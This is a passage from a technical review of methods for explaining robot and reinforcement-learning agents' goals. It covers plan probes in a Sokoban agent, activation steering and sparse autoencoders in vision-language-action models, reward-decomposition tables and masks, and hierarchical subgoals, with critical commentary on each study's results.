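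The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and whether and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The labels came from the agent's later actions. To check that the probes weren't working out the answers by themselves, the researchers trained others directly on the agent's raw input, a symbolic description of the board, and these did far worse.

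The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate, which suggests the network was still improving its plan.

For the intervention, the researchers built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and also added a direction that pointed towards the long route. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route.

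| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe direction | Agent's route, random direction | Box's route, probe direction | Box's route, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between directions. A success rate of 56.2% is therefore less impressive than it would seem without this comparison. The differences from the random changes are still large in most cases, which is good evidence that the agent follows these internal plans.

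A similar plan in the storeroom robot would help the bystander by showing that the robot is about to go south and then west. But a plan isn't a goal either. After every successful intervention, the agent still put boxes on targets, and only its way of doing so changed.

The method would also be harder to apply to most robots. The Sokoban network keeps a separate set of activations for each square, so the researchers knew which activations to examine. A robot with a camera has no such built-in match between activations and locations. Bush and colleagues also leave open whether other kinds of agent learn to plan in less structured environments.

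### Speed and height

In vision-language-action models, researchers first found factors for how a robot arm moves. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that these models were built from language models. Each neuron in certain layers adds a fixed list of numbers to the network's calculation, and comparing this list with the model's vocabulary shows which words the neuron makes more likely. The researchers picked groups of neurons associated with words such as "fast", "slow" and "up", and held their activations at a fixed value while the model controlled an arm.

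In simulation, the "fast" groups made OpenVLA's movements 27.73% larger on average than the "slow" groups. The researchers then tried the method on a real arm with a model called π0-FAST. The "low" neurons produced the lowest carrying height and the "slow" neurons the slowest movements, but "high" and "fast" differed little from the unmodified model. The speed result is less direct than the height result because, in the speed test, the arm carried out only the unmodified commands, which the researchers compared with the commands the modified model would have given.

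These are movement tendencies. An arm can move slowly towards a cup, a plate or a wall, so the factor might help explain why a delivery took so long, but not what the arm was delivering.

### Objects, places and tasks

The choice of an object is closer to a goal. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, gave a real arm running π0.5 a choice between a banana and a metal fork to put in a blender. They trained a probe on 50 ordinary runs to predict which object the arm would take. During new runs, whenever the probe's score fell below the range for "banana", they made the smallest change to the activations that would bring it up to that range:

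u = (lowest acceptable score − current score) × w / ‖w‖²

The arm took the banana in 52% of runs without the change and in all 50 runs with it. In a similar test, where the arm chose between a glass bowl and a plastic one for an oven, the change raised the share of runs with the glass bowl from 48% to 100%. Rewording the instruction was much less effective, with the arm taking the banana in 40% of runs and the glass bowl in 62%. The method could also change how the arm held an object. It raised the share of runs in which the arm picked up a mug of coffee by the handle from 14% to 74%.

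The results on the physical robot are strong, but the arm only had to pick up the right object, not complete the task. The probe was also trained on runs of the same task, so its direction might represent the banana or something else in this scene that correlated with choosing it.

Grant and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish between an object and its usual place. In models such as π0.5, one part of the network processes the images and the instruction, while another, called the *action expert*, turns the result into movements. The researchers recorded the action expert's activations during one task and put them into the action expert during another. In simulation, π0.5's movements then resembled those of the recorded task 99.6% of the time. For two other models, the figures were 52.1% and 57.0%.

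They repeated the test on a real arm with two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. The arm did the recorded task instead of the requested one in 26 of 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, but never did so without the change. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and picked up the wrong block or closed on empty air.

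Grant and colleagues conclude that the expert encodes a movement tied to fixed coordinates and does not represent the object. This conclusion may be too strong, because they replaced activations at every step in the last two of the expert's 18 layers, where the movement may already have been almost fully computed. The unmodified policy did go to the moved object, so an earlier part of the network must have responded to the object's position.

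Another of their experiments found a better candidate for a goal. They removed the instruction and edited the activations in the part of the network that normally processes it. This restored the choice of the right task in four of the five models. Random edits and edits for the wrong task did not restore it. The edited factor therefore seems to select a task. But the models had already learned these tasks, and a model can select a familiar task without being able to pursue it when the surroundings change.

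When an instruction reaches the network but doesn't affect the robot's movements, it must stop having an effect somewhere in between. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) investigates where this happens by swapping activations in the parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 that generate movements.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find what researchers think to look for. Listing the factors in a network without choosing them first would be useful, but it is difficult because each activation usually mixes many factors, and each factor is spread over many activations.

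A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that separates them. It rebuilds each list of activations x as a sum of directions:

x̂ = b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ

Each u is a direction that stays the same for every input, and each α measures how active that direction is at the moment. Training makes two things small at once, the error in rebuilding x and the total activity:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + … + αₘ)

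A larger λ leaves fewer directions active at a time. If training goes well, each direction follows one quantity, such as whether the gripper is closed.

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) applied the method to π0.5 and OpenVLA in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. Most of the factors they found corresponded to memorised sequences from particular training demonstrations. A minority were more general, such as those for grasping and carrying, and changing these affected a simulated arm in the expected way across different tasks. Models trained on larger and more varied data had more of the general kind. A memorised factor can still be informative, because when one is active, the best explanation for a movement may be that the arm is repeating a demonstration.

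But the share of general factors may depend on the method. Swann and colleagues averaged the activations over all positions in the input, which include patches of the image and words of the instruction. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) trained their autoencoder on each position separately and found many factors that kept their meaning in new runs. Grant and colleagues' results also suggest that averaging loses important information. When they averaged π0.5's action positions and ran the model on the rebuilt activations, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the rebuilt activations captured over 95% of the variation.

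Ahmed and colleagues use such factors to explain failures. Suppose a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl. An observer can't tell whether the robot misjudged the bowl's position or closed too early. If the factor for "gripper closes next" is active while the one for "gripper near the bowl" is not, their method reports that the decision to close came too early.

### Who decides what a factor means?

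Such an explanation depends on the names people choose for the factors. A researcher looks at the moments when a factor is most active, notices that the arm is near a bowl each time, and calls it the bowl factor. Someone else might notice that the arm is low, or that the left side of the image is dark. Atrey and colleagues found the same weakness in claims based on saliency maps. Häon and colleagues give an example from their own method, in which "slow" neurons could make an arm slow and careful or slow and stuck. They also found that a factor's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

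Buurmeijer and colleagues reply by choosing in advance what to look for, so that they can compare the probe's output with a known answer. Ahmed and colleagues do something similar for sparse autoencoders, fixing a list of possible names before looking at any activations. They name a factor only if the description is true almost every time the factor is active, and they keep the name only if it is still at least 90% precise in runs not used to choose it. For OpenVLA, these runs included a task new to the method. Random directions, individual neurons and an untrained copy of OpenVLA produced no names that passed.

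They then tested the names in simulation by holding a named factor at a high value. OpenVLA's arm moved in the named way in at least 92% of steps for 12 of 14 movements, compared with at most 25% before.

With π0.5, the same test produced the opposite movement. Amplifying the factor for moving in one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while the share was 48% when random factors were amplified. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the factor's name is still correct, because every direction in the network's activations that predicts this movement has the same reversed effect, including those found by ordinary probes. The name is reasonable as a description of when the factor is active, but saying that the arm moved left because its "left" factor was high would still be misleading.

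Accurate names don't guarantee an accurate explanation either. A language model used the record of active factors to write a short note on each failure, and it identified the right type of failure for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and 3 of 8 failures on a real arm. Its main mistake was confusing failures to grasp a lid with failures to put it in place, because factors for holding the lid were briefly active even when the arm never grasped it.

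The list of names also limits what the method can find. It contains states, such as "bowl grasped", and immediate decisions, such as "arm goes down next", but no final goals, so the method could not name any factor as a final goal.

Even a list that included final goals would not settle whether the storeroom robot is heading for the shelf or the wall. If the two were together in every recorded trip, a factor could pass the naming test under either name. The engineer would still have to move the shelf, see whether the factor followed the shelf or the wall, and then change the factor to see whether the robot changed course.

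## How can features be tied to each separate goal?

Researchers can tie features to separate goals by giving the network one output for each reward component and measuring how much each feature contributes to each output. They can also train the network to select the part of its input that matters for each component. Tests so far have used games, simple simulations and a controller for phone antennas, but no physical robots.

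### Separate outputs, weighted afterwards

The first approach fills in the table of features and rewards described earlier. Terra, Inam and Fersman (2022), in *BEERL*, do this in five steps:

1. The designer writes the reward components so that their values all fall in the same range, such as −1 to 1, and gives each component c a weight w_c for its importance.
2. The network learns a separate Q-value q_c for each component, without the weights.
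3. A final layer applies the weights and adds up the results, and the agent takes the action with the highest total: Q(s, a) = Σ_c w_c q_c(s, a).
4. An attribution method measures how much each feature i contributes to each q_c, just before the weights come in. Call this contribution M_ic.
5. Multiplying M_ic by w_c gives the feature's contribution to the total through that component.

*Explaining Operation of a Neural Network* (2025), a patent application that appears to describe the same method, allows several techniques for the fourth step: replacing a feature with zero, its average or a value from another recorded situation, or tracing the output back through the network's connections. Only some of these techniques make the rows and columns add up exactly.

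Terra and colleagues give the table both before and after weighting. One of their examples is *cart-pole*, a standard simulated problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent receives four features: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Its reward has one component for keeping the cart near the centre (weight 0.2) and another for keeping the pole upright (weight 0.8).

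Before weighting, every feature except the cart's position contributed more to the cart component than to the pole component, but the pole component dominated after weighting. The first table shows what the network has learned about each reward, and the second shows how much that affects the total. If the agent kept dropping the pole, an engineer could compare the tables to see whether the network had learned the pole component badly or the designer had given it too little weight.

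However, a component can make up most of the total without determining which action is chosen. The pole component averaged about 68 of the 86 weighted points for each action, so it gave little reason to prefer either.

Because the weights are applied last, an engineer can also change them without retraining. The patent application suggests doing this to move a simulated moon lander to a task where its legs matter more. But each q_c predicts future reward under the old policy, so the predictions no longer apply if the new weights change what the agent does later. If the q_c values are exact, choosing actions by the new weighted totals would do at least as well under the new weights as keeping the old policy, but retraining might find a better policy.

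### Comparing two actions and shortening the answer

Terra and colleagues explain why an agent chose one action over another by subtracting the rejected action's table from the chosen action's. They then apply the minimal sufficient explanation to single cells instead of whole reward components, which gives a short list of feature-and-reward pairs that outweigh all the disadvantages.

They tried this on a version of Lunar Lander with eight features and seven reward components, so each table had 56 cells. In one situation the agent fired its right engine instead of doing nothing, and four cells were enough to justify this:

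- horizontal position, through the position reward
- horizontal position, through the velocity reward
- vertical speed, through the velocity reward
- contact of one leg with the ground, through the velocity reward

A compression step then reduced this list to two reward components, position and velocity. In cart-pole, two cells justified pushing right instead of left, and the same step reduced them to one input feature.

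The shortened explanations are easier to read, but the one for the lander is an ordinary goal-level explanation and the one for cart-pole is an ordinary feature-level explanation. Neither shows the link between features and rewards that the table was built to show. It would make sense to keep the full list available for an engineer who wants to know why the velocity reward favoured the right engine.

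The cells also leave out part of the difference between two actions, because each feature's contribution is measured from the action's average value, and those averages may differ. In cart-pole the averages differed by only about 0.02 points in total, but the gap could be large for an action that is usually much better or worse than the others, and it would not be attributed to any feature.

### The focus value

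A designer may want to know whether the network uses sensible features for each reward without reading the whole table. For this, Terra and colleagues use a *focus value*. The designer first fills in a relevance table, with a number N_ic from 0 to 1 for how relevant each feature should be to each reward. This is the one for cart-pole:

| Feature | Cart component | Pole component |
|---|---|---|
| Cart position | 1.0 | 0.5 |
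| Cart velocity | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pole angle | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Pole angular velocity | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The focus value of a component is the average relevance of the features, weighted by how much the network uses them:

F_c = Σ_i M_ic N_ic / Σ_i M_ic

The formula must use the absolute values of the contributions, because positive and negative contributions could otherwise cancel out and make the denominator zero.

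The focus values were 0.759 for the cart component and 0.945 for the pole component, giving an unweighted average of 0.852. Weighting them by importance gives 0.2 × 0.759 + 0.8 × 0.945 = 0.908, which is higher because the network did better on the more important component.

The lowest possible value with this relevance table is 0.5, not 0, so these numbers are less impressive than they look. A network that used all four features equally would score 0.75 for the cart and 0.875 for the pole, so the cart component's 0.759 shows almost no focus. The formula implies that only about 52% of the contributions to the cart component came from the two features marked as fully relevant. For the pole component, the share was about 89%.

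Focus values for different components are hard to compare because equal use of all features can give each component a different score. In Lunar Lander, one leg component scored 0.787 and the side-engine component scored 0.785. Equal use of all eight features would have given 0.563 for the leg and 0.875 for the side engine. The side engine's figure is high because the designers had marked almost every feature as relevant to it. The leg component was therefore much better focused than equal use, while the side-engine component was worse.

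The relevance table also assumes that the designer knows which features should matter and that these are the same in every situation. Terra and colleagues attribute the cart component's low score to a large contribution from the pole's angular velocity, which they had marked as only half relevant. But when the pole starts to fall, the agent has to move the cart to catch it, so the pole's motion helps predict where the cart will be. A network that ignored this motion might therefore score higher while predicting the cart's position less accurately.

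A high focus value would not reveal a wrong goal either. If the storeroom robot had learned to head for the west wall instead of the shelf, its position could still be the most important feature for the shelf reward, as the designer expected.

### The antenna test

The main test of *BEERL* was on a controller that tilts mobile-phone antennas. The tilt affects the network's coverage and capacity, and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Optimization* describes the task as optimising the two together. In the patent application's version, the controller can tilt an antenna up, tilt it down or leave it alone. It receives six statistics, three about signal quality and three about data speed. Its four reward components are average signal quality, average speed, traffic quality and a weighted bitrate.

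The statistic for the best signals (the 90th percentile) was the most important feature. Before weighting, it contributed slightly more to the bitrate component than to traffic quality. Traffic quality had a high weight of 30, so after weighting, the feature affected the total mainly through that component.

The bitrate and average signal quality components contributed least to the total. The weighted figures alone could not show whether the network had failed to learn these components or the designer had given them low weights. The unweighted table showed that the low weights were responsible. An engineer who wanted more emphasis on bitrate could therefore start by raising its weight instead of retraining the network.

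The researchers in the 2022 study used the explanations to find biases among the reward components, then adjusted the weights to address them. This is useful for engineers, although they might also have found the biases with a plain reward chart. The patent application also suggests removing features that contribute little, such as the statistic for the slowest data speeds. That seems riskier, because a feature that contributes little on average may be essential in a rare situation.

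The patent application mentions a robot that sorts faulty computer chips from good ones, but only to illustrate the method. A relevance table for this robot might show that a hole in a chip should matter a lot for recognising faulty chips and less for recognising good ones.

### Training a mask for each reward

*BEERL* trains the network first and then measures what it uses. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, instead make the selection of features part of training. (They are a different group from the Lu and colleagues who probed OpenVLA.)

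Their method turns the state s into a set of learned features ψ(s). For each reward component i, a small network produces a *mask*, m_i(s), which lets some of these features through and blocks others:

x_i = m_i(s) × ψ(s)

The result, x_i, is the part of the state that should matter for reward i. Four training objectives, or losses, shape the features and the masks:

- *Ignoring irrelevant changes.* The features should stay nearly the same when something irrelevant in the image changes. For Atari games, Lu and colleagues treat the score display as irrelevant. They blend the image with another from which the score has been removed, altering only the strength of its Fourier waves and leaving their positions alone. They then maximise the similarity of ψ before and after.
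- *Sufficiency.* The selected parts should contain enough information to predict the reward, so training minimises ‖Σ_i R(x_i, a) − r‖, where R is a network that predicts a component's reward from its selected part of the state and the action.
- *Sparsity.* The masks should let through as little as possible, so training penalises their total size, Σ_i |m_i(s)|.
- *Separation.* The parts selected for different rewards should have little in common. Training minimises their mutual information, which measures how much one part reveals about another.

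The method has two versions. *R-Mask* learns the masks by predicting the next reward, and the designer specifies only the number of components. In *Q-Mask*, the designer supplies the reward for each component, and each Q-value depends only on its own part of the state, x_i. The update rule is otherwise the same as in reward decomposition.

Q-Mask has to learn which information to use and how to act at the same time, and a bad choice of information early on can interfere with learning to act.

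### What the masks showed

Lu and colleagues tested both versions, Q-Mask and R-Mask, on a small grid where they knew which features should matter. The agent receives the coordinates of itself, a treasure and a monster. It earns 2 points for reaching the treasure and loses 2 for landing on the monster. Ideally, the treasure mask would block the monster's coordinates and the monster mask would block the treasure's. A mask counts as effective if its distance from this ideal is below 1. Over ten runs, the average distance was 0.507 for Q-Mask and 1.913 for R-Mask, whose treasure mask still let through some information about the monster.

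The ideal masks are right for predicting the next reward, but they can hide features that affect a Q-value. Suppose the agent is in the first column of a row, the monster in the third and the treasure in the fourth, and the discount factor is 0.95. If the monster were out of the way, moving right would be worth 2 × 0.95² = 1.81 treasure points. With the monster in the row, the agent needs two more steps to go round it, so the same move is worth 2 × 0.95⁴ = 1.63. The treasure estimate therefore depends on the monster's position, and masking it makes the estimate less accurate. The relevance table for cart-pole has the same problem, as did the earlier example of a target behind a row of crates.

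The other tests used two Atari games. In Gopher, a farmer earns 0.8 points for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling in a hole. In one situation, the agent moved left instead of moving left and striking:

| Component | Left | Left and strike | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.882 | 0.486 | +0.396 |
| Ground | 0.683 | 0.730 | −0.047 |
| Total | 1.565 | 1.216 | +0.349 |

The agent chose to move left rather than strike because of the gopher reward, and R-Mask's mask for that reward covered the gopher and the farmer. Lu and colleagues conclude that the agent was getting into position to earn both rewards. This is plausible, but neither the mask nor the table shows such a plan. The mask is also the same for every action, so it can't show which feature made moving left better than striking.

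With ordinary reward decomposition, a saliency map for the ground reward's Q-value highlighted the scoreboard. Lu and colleagues regard this as a mistake, because the score changes only after the agent has earned the reward. When they also trained the network to predict the next reward, a map of that prediction highlighted the ground and the farmer instead. The second map makes more sense to a person, but the first may describe the agent more accurately. If the Q-value does depend on the scoreboard, an explanation should show that dependence.

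In Ms. Pacman, the masks for ghosts and energy pills often looked alike, since the agent can eat a ghost only after eating a pill. Compact masks for the dots were rare, probably because dots are scattered all over the maze.

Lu and colleagues also measured how often the agent made the same decision from the masked state as from the full one. With R-Mask, it did so 84.6% of the time in Gopher and 65.8% in Ms. Pacman, so the Ms. Pacman masks left out something that affected about a third of decisions. Without the sparsity and separation losses, agreement in Ms. Pacman was 88.2%, but the masks kept about 93% of the state and so explained very little.

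The masks didn't seem to make the agents much worse at playing. In a rough comparison of final scores, R-Mask reached 8,671 in Gopher, compared with 7,881 for ordinary reward decomposition, and 6,962 in Ms. Pacman, compared with 5,810. In another comparison in the same paper, R-Mask was slightly behind in Gopher.

### How far each method can be trusted

The methods differ in what the designer has to supply and in what the agent actually uses:

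| | BEERL | R-Mask | Q-Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer supplies | Reward components, ranges and weights | Number of components, and what is irrelevant | Reward components, and what is irrelevant |
| Q-values are based on | Full state | Full state | Selected parts only |
| A cell shows | How far a feature raises or lowers one action's value | How much of a feature the mask lets through to predict a reward | How much of a feature the mask lets through to a Q-value |

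The component values in *BEERL* are faithful by construction, because the agent adds them up to choose its action. The division of each value among the features is only an estimate, which depends on what the attribution method substitutes for a missing feature. In Beechey and colleagues' terms, this division explains a prediction of reward, not how much worse the agent would do without the feature.

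Q-Mask gives a stronger guarantee about features, since a Q-value can't depend on information that its mask blocks completely. But a mask may reduce a feature to a tiny value without blocking it, and a later layer can amplify that value. In Ms. Pacman, the masks let through only about 0.03% of the state on average, yet the agent earned about two thirds as much reward as with masks that let through much more. Either the agent needed very little information, or it used more than the almost blank masks showed.

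R-Mask does not guarantee this, because it computes its Q-values from the full state. Its masks show which features are enough to predict the next reward, and these may differ from the features that drove the choice.

### The cost of a full table

The number of cells is the number of features times the number of reward components times the number of actions:

| System | Features | Components | Actions | Cells |
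|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Antenna | 6 | 4 | 3 | 72 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 7 | 4 | 224 |

Computation doesn't have to grow as fast. An attribution method that hides features gets every component's value for every action from each run of the network, so adding a reward component requires no extra runs. Adding a feature takes more computation, at least with exact Shapley values. Methods that trace an output back through the network usually need a separate pass for each output, which would mean 28 passes for the lander. With masks, each component needs its own small network, and the separation loss compares every pair of components, so three components give 3 pairs and seven give 21.

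For a person, the number of cells is probably the bigger problem. When the features are pixels, a picture helps because a person can take in a whole saliency map at a glance. Anderson and colleagues made use of this by giving each reward bar its own saliency map. A robot's joint angles and battery level have no natural visual layout.

Some researchers also divide rewards by when they will arrive, which adds another dimension to the table. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues explain an action by the sequence of future outcomes expected to follow it in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025). In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024), the ball in Breakout was important for predicting the reward 40 steps ahead but not the reward at the next step. Dividing rewards by time could help explain a detour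 like the storeroom robot's, but dividing the lander's table into 40 time steps would increase it from 224 cells to 8,960.

### Later work

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 improve either goal-level or feature-level explanations without linking features to individual goals. Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025), in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, build feature explanations into the policy network. Their agent performed almost as well as the best deep-learning method at allocating mobile network capacity. Its explanations of overall behaviour also correlated strongly with those of DeepLIFT, a method that traces outputs back through a network. However, the agent's explanations cover the policy's output as a whole, not each reward.

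*ReShap* (2026) applies Shapley values to agents with many features and several actions. It first condenses each state into a shorter list of features, which would also reduce the number of rows in a table like *BEERL*'s. Like Beechey and colleagues, it warns against simply blanking out features.

Neither *BEERL* nor causal state distillation came with a user study. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their reading of the masks is partly subjective and leave a user study for later. Terra's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Telecommunications* (2026), treats explanations based on reward decomposition as suitable for technical users and produces written ones for everyone else. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) turns such written explanations into rules that researchers can check against the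 agent's decisions. This tests whether the text is accurate, but not whether a reader can use it.

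## How does the robot's current subgoal change what an explanation means?

Reward values and feature rankings both depend on what the robot is about to do, which depends partly on its current subgoal. A bar chart of either can fit several plans, but a person who also knows the subgoal can often tell which plan the chart belongs to, if the robot is really pursuing the subgoal it reports.

Such subgoals often come from a *hierarchical controller*, in which an upper policy sets targets for a lower one.

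### Halfway between two targets

Rietz, Magg and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations*, studied the problem in a simulated arena much like the storeroom. The arena is 12 metres square, with one target on the left, one on the right, and an obstacle that matters mainly on the way to the left target. The robot moves 25 centimetres at a time and has to visit both targets in either order. Its reward has a navigation component, which penalises it more the further it is from the targets it hasn't visited, and an obstacle component, which penalises it more the closer it is to the obstacle.

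The first robot they trained used reward decomposition but had no subgoals. They placed it exactly in the centre, with neither target visited. Its values slightly favoured east over west, and the expected obstacle penalties were very small. There are at least two ways to read this:

- The robot will carry on to the right-hand target, so the obstacle doesn't matter.
- The robot will take one step east and then drive to the left-hand target by a route that avoids the obstacle.

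The researchers then changed the flag for the right-hand target to "visited". The expected obstacle penalties became noticeably larger, although nothing in the arena had moved. So the chart depended on where the robot had to go next but didn't show that destination. Even knowing that the robot now had to go left, they couldn't tell from the chart why it preferred south to north or west.

In a simulation, anyone can let the robot continue and watch, but Rietz and colleagues point out that a person near a real robot may have to decide whether to stop it before seeing where it goes.

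### One step under two subgoals

Their second robot had a hierarchical controller, based on an earlier design by Kulkarni and colleagues. It works like this:

1. The upper controller picks one of 121 points on an 11 by 11 grid laid over the arena.
2. The lower controller receives this point as an extra input.
3. The lower controller drives towards the point. Its navigation component now depends on the distance to the point instead of the distance to the targets, while its obstacle component stays the same.
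4. When the lower controller's attempt ends, the upper controller picks another point.

The researchers trained both robots until they succeeded in every recent attempt. They compared two situations for the second robot that differed only in the subgoal. The robot preferred south when the obstacle lay between it and the subgoal, and east when the obstacle was out of the way.

The obstacle value of a step east was ten times larger in the first situation than in the second. The step takes the robot to the same place and brings the same immediate penalty both times, but a Q-value also counts later penalties, which depend on the subgoal. For example, suppose the step brings a penalty of 0.1 points. If the robot then drives away from the obstacle, the total might stay at −0.1, but if it has to pass the obstacle, later penalties of 0.9 might bring the total to −1.0.

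Someone who saw only the −1.0 might think the step itself was dangerous. If they also knew the subgoal, they could work out that the danger lies further along the route.

### Why the subgoal isn't enough

Rietz and colleagues don't think the subgoal could replace the chart. The subgoal shows roughly where the robot is heading, but it doesn't explain a particular step. When the obstacle was in the way, the robot went south to avoid the larger penalties nearer the obstacle, not to get closer to the subgoal. A bystander who knew only the subgoal could easily take this step for a mistake, but the reward difference between south and east explained it.

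A subgoal also covers only a short stretch of the route. The upper controller's reward encouraged it to pick points that the lower controller could reach within ten steps, which is at most 2.5 metres. The lower controller's values cover nothing beyond the subgoal, so they could show almost no penalty for an obstacle just before the upper controller picked a point beyond it. Someone who wants to know which target the robot will visit first may still have to guess.

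The experiment also produced no explanation of why the upper controller picked a particular point. The method allows reward decomposition at both levels, but the researchers gave the upper controller an undivided reward.

### Values that change after the behaviour has settled

Rietz and colleagues criticise the reward values on which their own explanations rely. A policy often settles before its value estimates do, because the robot only needs the best action to have the highest value, even if the values themselves are wrong. In their experiment, the obstacle values for six test situations kept changing drastically long after the upper controller had reached a success rate of almost 100%. If they had stopped training at a different moment, the robot might have behaved just as well, but the explanations of its behaviour might have been quite different.

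Even a stable value can be hard to interpret. Suppose the obstacle lies between the robot and its subgoal, but the expected penalty is close to zero. The robot may have learned to avoid the obstacle perfectly, or it may not yet have learned that hitting it brings a penalty. Knowing the subgoal doesn't show which is true. A reader can make sense of the chart only by assuming that the robot behaves well, which is a problem if the explanation is meant to show whether it does.

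The researchers also designed the hierarchy and the reward components by hand. They chose map coordinates as subgoals, so a person learns a place from each subgoal. A different hierarchy would have given a different kind of context. The researchers compared the charts themselves and ran no user study, so their experiment can't show that other people understand the robot better when they know its subgoal.

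Some newer robots produce subgoals that are easier to read. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes how π0.5 predicts a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", before generating the movements for it. Hi Robot uses a vision-language model to break a complex task into steps, which it passes to a separate low-level policy. But a readable subgoal doesn't show why the robot chose it. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, methods that pick subgoals from recorded data still give little insight into why they pick particular states.

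### Saliency maps and the next turn

Rietz and colleagues expect saliency maps to be ambiguous in the same way. The pedestrians a self-driving car has to consider at a junction depend on which way it will turn. A saliency map may highlight some of these pedestrians, but it doesn't show which turn the car is going to make. The researchers didn't test this, since they made no saliency maps, but it fits the experiment by Towers and colleagues, in which people couldn't identify an agent's goal from saliency maps.

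*Explaining Navigation Decisions* later measured a related problem in simulated robots that follow written directions, where each part of the directions works as a subgoal. Maps from an existing method, TAM, were 96.8% similar across different parts of a route, so they hardly changed when the subgoal did.

The paper proposes a method that accounts for the stage of the instruction. It estimates how much each pairing of a word with an image patch contributed to the chosen action, for both the current camera image and earlier ones. The average position of the influential words shows roughly which part of the instruction each image belongs to. The method then gives more weight to earlier images that belong to the same part as the current one. If the instruction is to walk past a pool table and stop in front of a television, old images of the pool table should have little effect on the explanation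 for stopping. The method reduced the similarity between stages to 57.4%.

A map that changes more isn't necessarily more accurate. The TAM maps were also very diffuse, and two maps that are bright almost everywhere will look alike whatever the robot is doing. A better test is to hide the highlighted areas and measure how much the robot's probability of choosing the same action drops. On one set of routes, the new method scored 0.320 on this test and the next best method scored 0.177. On another set, the scores were almost equal, at 0.285 and 0.278. Most of the improvement from the method's two refinements came from a filter that removes isolated bright spots. Adding the stage weighting raised the score only from 0.308 to 0.320.

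The method may still help diagnose mistakes. In one failure, the robot turned left when it should have gone through a doorway on the right before crossing a hallway. The influential words were already those about the hallway, which suggests that the robot had moved on to the next subgoal too early. The researchers also made maps for two routes walked by a physical humanoid robot, a Unitree G1, but only inspected them by eye.

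### Explaining the choice of object

Another way to deal with the ambiguity is to explain larger actions. If several objects lie to the left of a robot's gripper, "move left" could be the start of a grasp for any of them. "Pick up the blue cube" avoids this ambiguity because the action includes the target.

Before their work on masks for each reward, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used this idea in two simulations in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*. In one, a robot arm with a suction cup picked up coloured cubes from a table that also held bowls. In the other, a flying robot looked for a place to land. Each action combined a built-in movement, such as picking up, with the point where the robot would carry it out.

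The robot's input is an overhead image of the scene that includes height. For each object property, a separate network produces a *Q-Map*, which gives every pixel a Q-value for acting at that point. The robot adds up the maps and acts at the pixel with the highest total. The arm had one map for shape, with a reward of 1 for a cube and 0 for a bowl, and one for colour, with a reward that rose in rainbow order from red to purple. The flying robot earned rewards for choosing a surface tilted by no more than five degrees and for choosing one that wasn't grey.

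In ten test runs, the arm made the best possible choice 90.9% of the time, compared with 87.6% for a version trained on the undivided reward. Both versions of the flying robot scored 90%, which means nine correct landings out of ten, since each made only one choice per run. These tests are too small to show that separate maps improve performance, though the maps don't seem to have harmed it.

In one scene, the arm chose between these three points:

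| Point | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cube (chosen) | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| Blue cube (A) | 0.577 | 0.426 | 1.003 |
| Red cube (B) | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

Compared with B, the chosen point was 0.540 better for colour and 0.229 worse for shape. Lu and colleagues turn such differences into sentences with a template, or give the numbers to ChatGPT so that people can ask questions. According to ChatGPT's explanation, the chosen cube was the better choice overall because of its colour value, although B had a higher shape value.

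The arithmetic is right, but the word "shape" is misleading. All three objects are cubes, and picking up any of them would earn the full shape reward, so the differences in the shape column can't come from their shapes. They might come from the chance of a successful grasp, the rewards expected from later picks, or errors in the learned values. A person who heard that the red cube was better for shape would probably look for a difference in shape that doesn't exist. The templates and ChatGPT make the values easier to read but add no evidence about what the values mean.

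Explaining larger actions also leaves the individual movements unexplained. In the storeroom, this approach would compare going to the west shelf with going to the east shelf, but not explain why the robot turned south on the way. Lu and colleagues accept that people rarely ask about individual movements of an arm. That seems reasonable for an arm picking up a cube, but less so for a robot that drives around people. When two objects have identical properties, their method accepts the robot's choice.

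### One map for each word

If the robot receives its goal as a sentence, an explanation can connect individual words to what the robot sees. In *Combined Text-Visual Attention Models for Robot Task Learning and Execution*, Rauso, Caccavale and Finzi built an agent that does this as part of choosing its actions. They tested it in MiniGrid, a set of simulated grid worlds, and not on a physical robot. The instructions were short, such as "go to the grey ball" or "pick up a box".

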